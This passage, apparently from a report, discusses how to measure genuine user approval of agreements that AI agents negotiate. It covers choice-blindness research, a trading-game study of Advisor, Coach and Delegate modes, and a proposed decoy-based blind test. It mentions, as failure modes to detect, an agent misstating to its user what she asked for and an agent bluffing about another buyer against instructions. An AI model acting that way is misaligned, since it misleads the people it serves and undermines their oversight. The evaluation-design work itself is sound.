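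Participants may have noticed but been too polite to say so. Hall and colleagues tried to make corrections easy by telling people that there was no time limit and that nobody would judge their opinions. Participants could also say they had misread the question. Afterwards, the experimenters asked increasingly direct questions about whether anything had seemed odd, which if anything would encourage people to claim they had noticed. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* also tested whether a tendency to go along with social demands explained the effect, and its data did not support this explanation.

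However, the review *Magic on the Menu* notes that the original experiment with faces worked better with a live experimenter than on a computer screen, so the effect might be weaker when someone reads an agreement in an app. Researchers have also found choice blindness with jam and tea, and *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* applied the method to politics, but the percentages for moral views come from 160 passers-by who had nothing at stake. People would also notice some mismatches, such as receiving a snowboard after asking for a bicycle.

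An agent's report can still misstate what a person said, as the altered questionnaire did. Suppose Ana has said that urgent need should come before courtesy, but her agent tells her, "As you asked, I put courtesy first." She might accept this and even explain why courtesy matters.

Her explanation could then change her view. Hall and colleagues suggest that some of the reversed opinions might have lasted if the experimenters hadn't revealed the trick. A checker who asks Ana to explain why an agreement is good before asking whether she approves may help create her approval. It is better to ask whether she approves before asking for her reasons.

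### Paying to stay in control

People also show approval by choosing an agent, and their choice may not match the results the agent gets. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) had 243 people play a trading game in groups of three. Players swapped coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each of them, and earned more money if they made better trades. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same language model, and could ignore the help on any turn.

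| Help available | What the model did | Preferred by | Share of the possible gain the group achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | Suggested a move that the player could change | 44% | 54% |
| Coach | Commented on the player's own move | 15% | 56% |
| Delegate | Made the move without asking | 19% | 62% |
| None | – | 21% | 54% |

The Advisor was the most popular, but the Delegate had the best results. Zhu and colleagues attribute this gap to how players used the advice. Players who asked the Advisor for an offer changed it 29% of the time, more often to make the trade smaller than larger. Only about 30% of players changed their offer after consulting the Coach.

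The evidence that the Delegate helped is weaker than the paper's abstract implies. The abstract calls the group's gain significant, but after correction for testing three kinds of help, a difference this large would arise by chance about 10% of the time. The figure for groups without help comes from an earlier experiment with different players. Time pressure also favoured the Delegate. Players had 60 seconds for each proposal, and the model took about 10 seconds to respond, which left less time to read the advice and edit the offer.

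It is also not clear that preferring the Advisor was a mistake for the individual. In games with a Delegate, people who never used it to make an offer earned slightly more on average than those who did. Players chose whether to use it, so those who didn't may have been better players. Even so, the table compares each person's preference with the whole group's earnings, and a player can gain from other people's delegation without delegating.

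People may also value control for its own sake. One participant liked the Advisor because "I still have full control". We estimate that this control cost roughly 60 cents a game, since the average bonus was $4.50 and individual players earned about 14% more in games with a Delegate than in games with an Advisor. Many people would pay 60 cents to make their own decisions, particularly if a decision involves giving way to someone else. A concession that Ana makes herself may mean more to her, and to Ben, than the same concession made by software.

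Zhu and colleagues give this reply some weight. They note that the cautious, even swaps people favour can show that someone is trustworthy, which would help in a longer relationship, though it earns nothing in a game between strangers. But the experiment can't show how much participants valued control, because nobody told them that the model traded better than people do. In a follow-up, researchers could tell participants the cost and have them choose again. Anyone who still chose the Advisor would value control at at least 60 cents.

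A person's approval of an agreement can mix two judgements, one about its terms and one about how much say she had, so a checker needs to ask about each separately. Someone may dislike good terms because she had no part in choosing them, or like poor terms because she chose them.

### A blind comparison with decoys

People who are asked whether they are satisfied with an agreement have nothing to compare it with, and they can tell which answer would please the person asking. A better test is to show them several possible agreements, without revealing which one their agent made, and ask them to choose. Anthropic's ranking question came close to this. The main thing it lacked was an agreement that the experimenters had reason to think was bad.

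A test for Mark's paints might use four cards:

| Price | How the agent got there | Why the card is included |
|---|---|---|
| $12 | Accepted a colleague's first offer | The real agreement |
| $14 | Named a price, and another colleague accepted it | A feasible alternative |
| $16 | Refused three offers and claimed to have another buyer | A decoy that breaks Mark's instructions |
| None | Kept the paints | The fallback |

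The alternatives must be feasible, or Mark may reject the real agreement in favour of one that no agent could have obtained. A checker who can't see both sides' encoded preferences can find feasible agreements by rerunning the negotiation several times, as Anthropic did with its parallel markets.

The cards should appear in random order and in the same plain style, with no phrase such as "as you asked". They should describe the agent's conduct as well as the price, because Mark cared about conduct. The checker should tell Mark beforehand that some agreements are invented, then reveal which ones after he has chosen and given his reasons.

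The decoys show how often people approve of bad agreements. If the checker also includes agreements known to be good, for example ones that users themselves proposed some weeks earlier, the three approval rates give an estimate of how many real agreements are satisfactory:

share satisfactory = (approval of real agreements − approval of decoys) ÷ (approval of known good agreements − approval of decoys)

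Suppose users approve 80% of real agreements and 90% of known good ones. If they approve 10% of the decoys, the estimate is (80 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10), or about 88%. If they approve 70% of the decoys, the estimate falls to (80 − 70) ÷ (90 − 70), or 50%, although the company could report 80% approval in both cases. With 100 independent answers of each kind, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way for the first estimate and about 48 for the second.

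The estimate depends on realistic decoys. If a decoy showed Mark's agent insulting a colleague, he would reject it at once, and the low approval rate for decoys would make his approval of the real agreement look more informative than it is. Decoys should go wrong in the ways that agents actually do, such as bluffing about another buyer or treating a preference as a fixed limit, and some should be only slightly wrong.

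The profile is also the only basis for calling a decoy bad. If Mark keeps choosing the $16 card, he may not have read the cards carefully, or he may mind haggling less than he told the interviewer. The checker can tell which is true by asking him again on another day with the same conduct and different prices. If he consistently prefers the extra money, the instruction poorly expressed what he wants, and the agent that followed it acted on the wrong preference.
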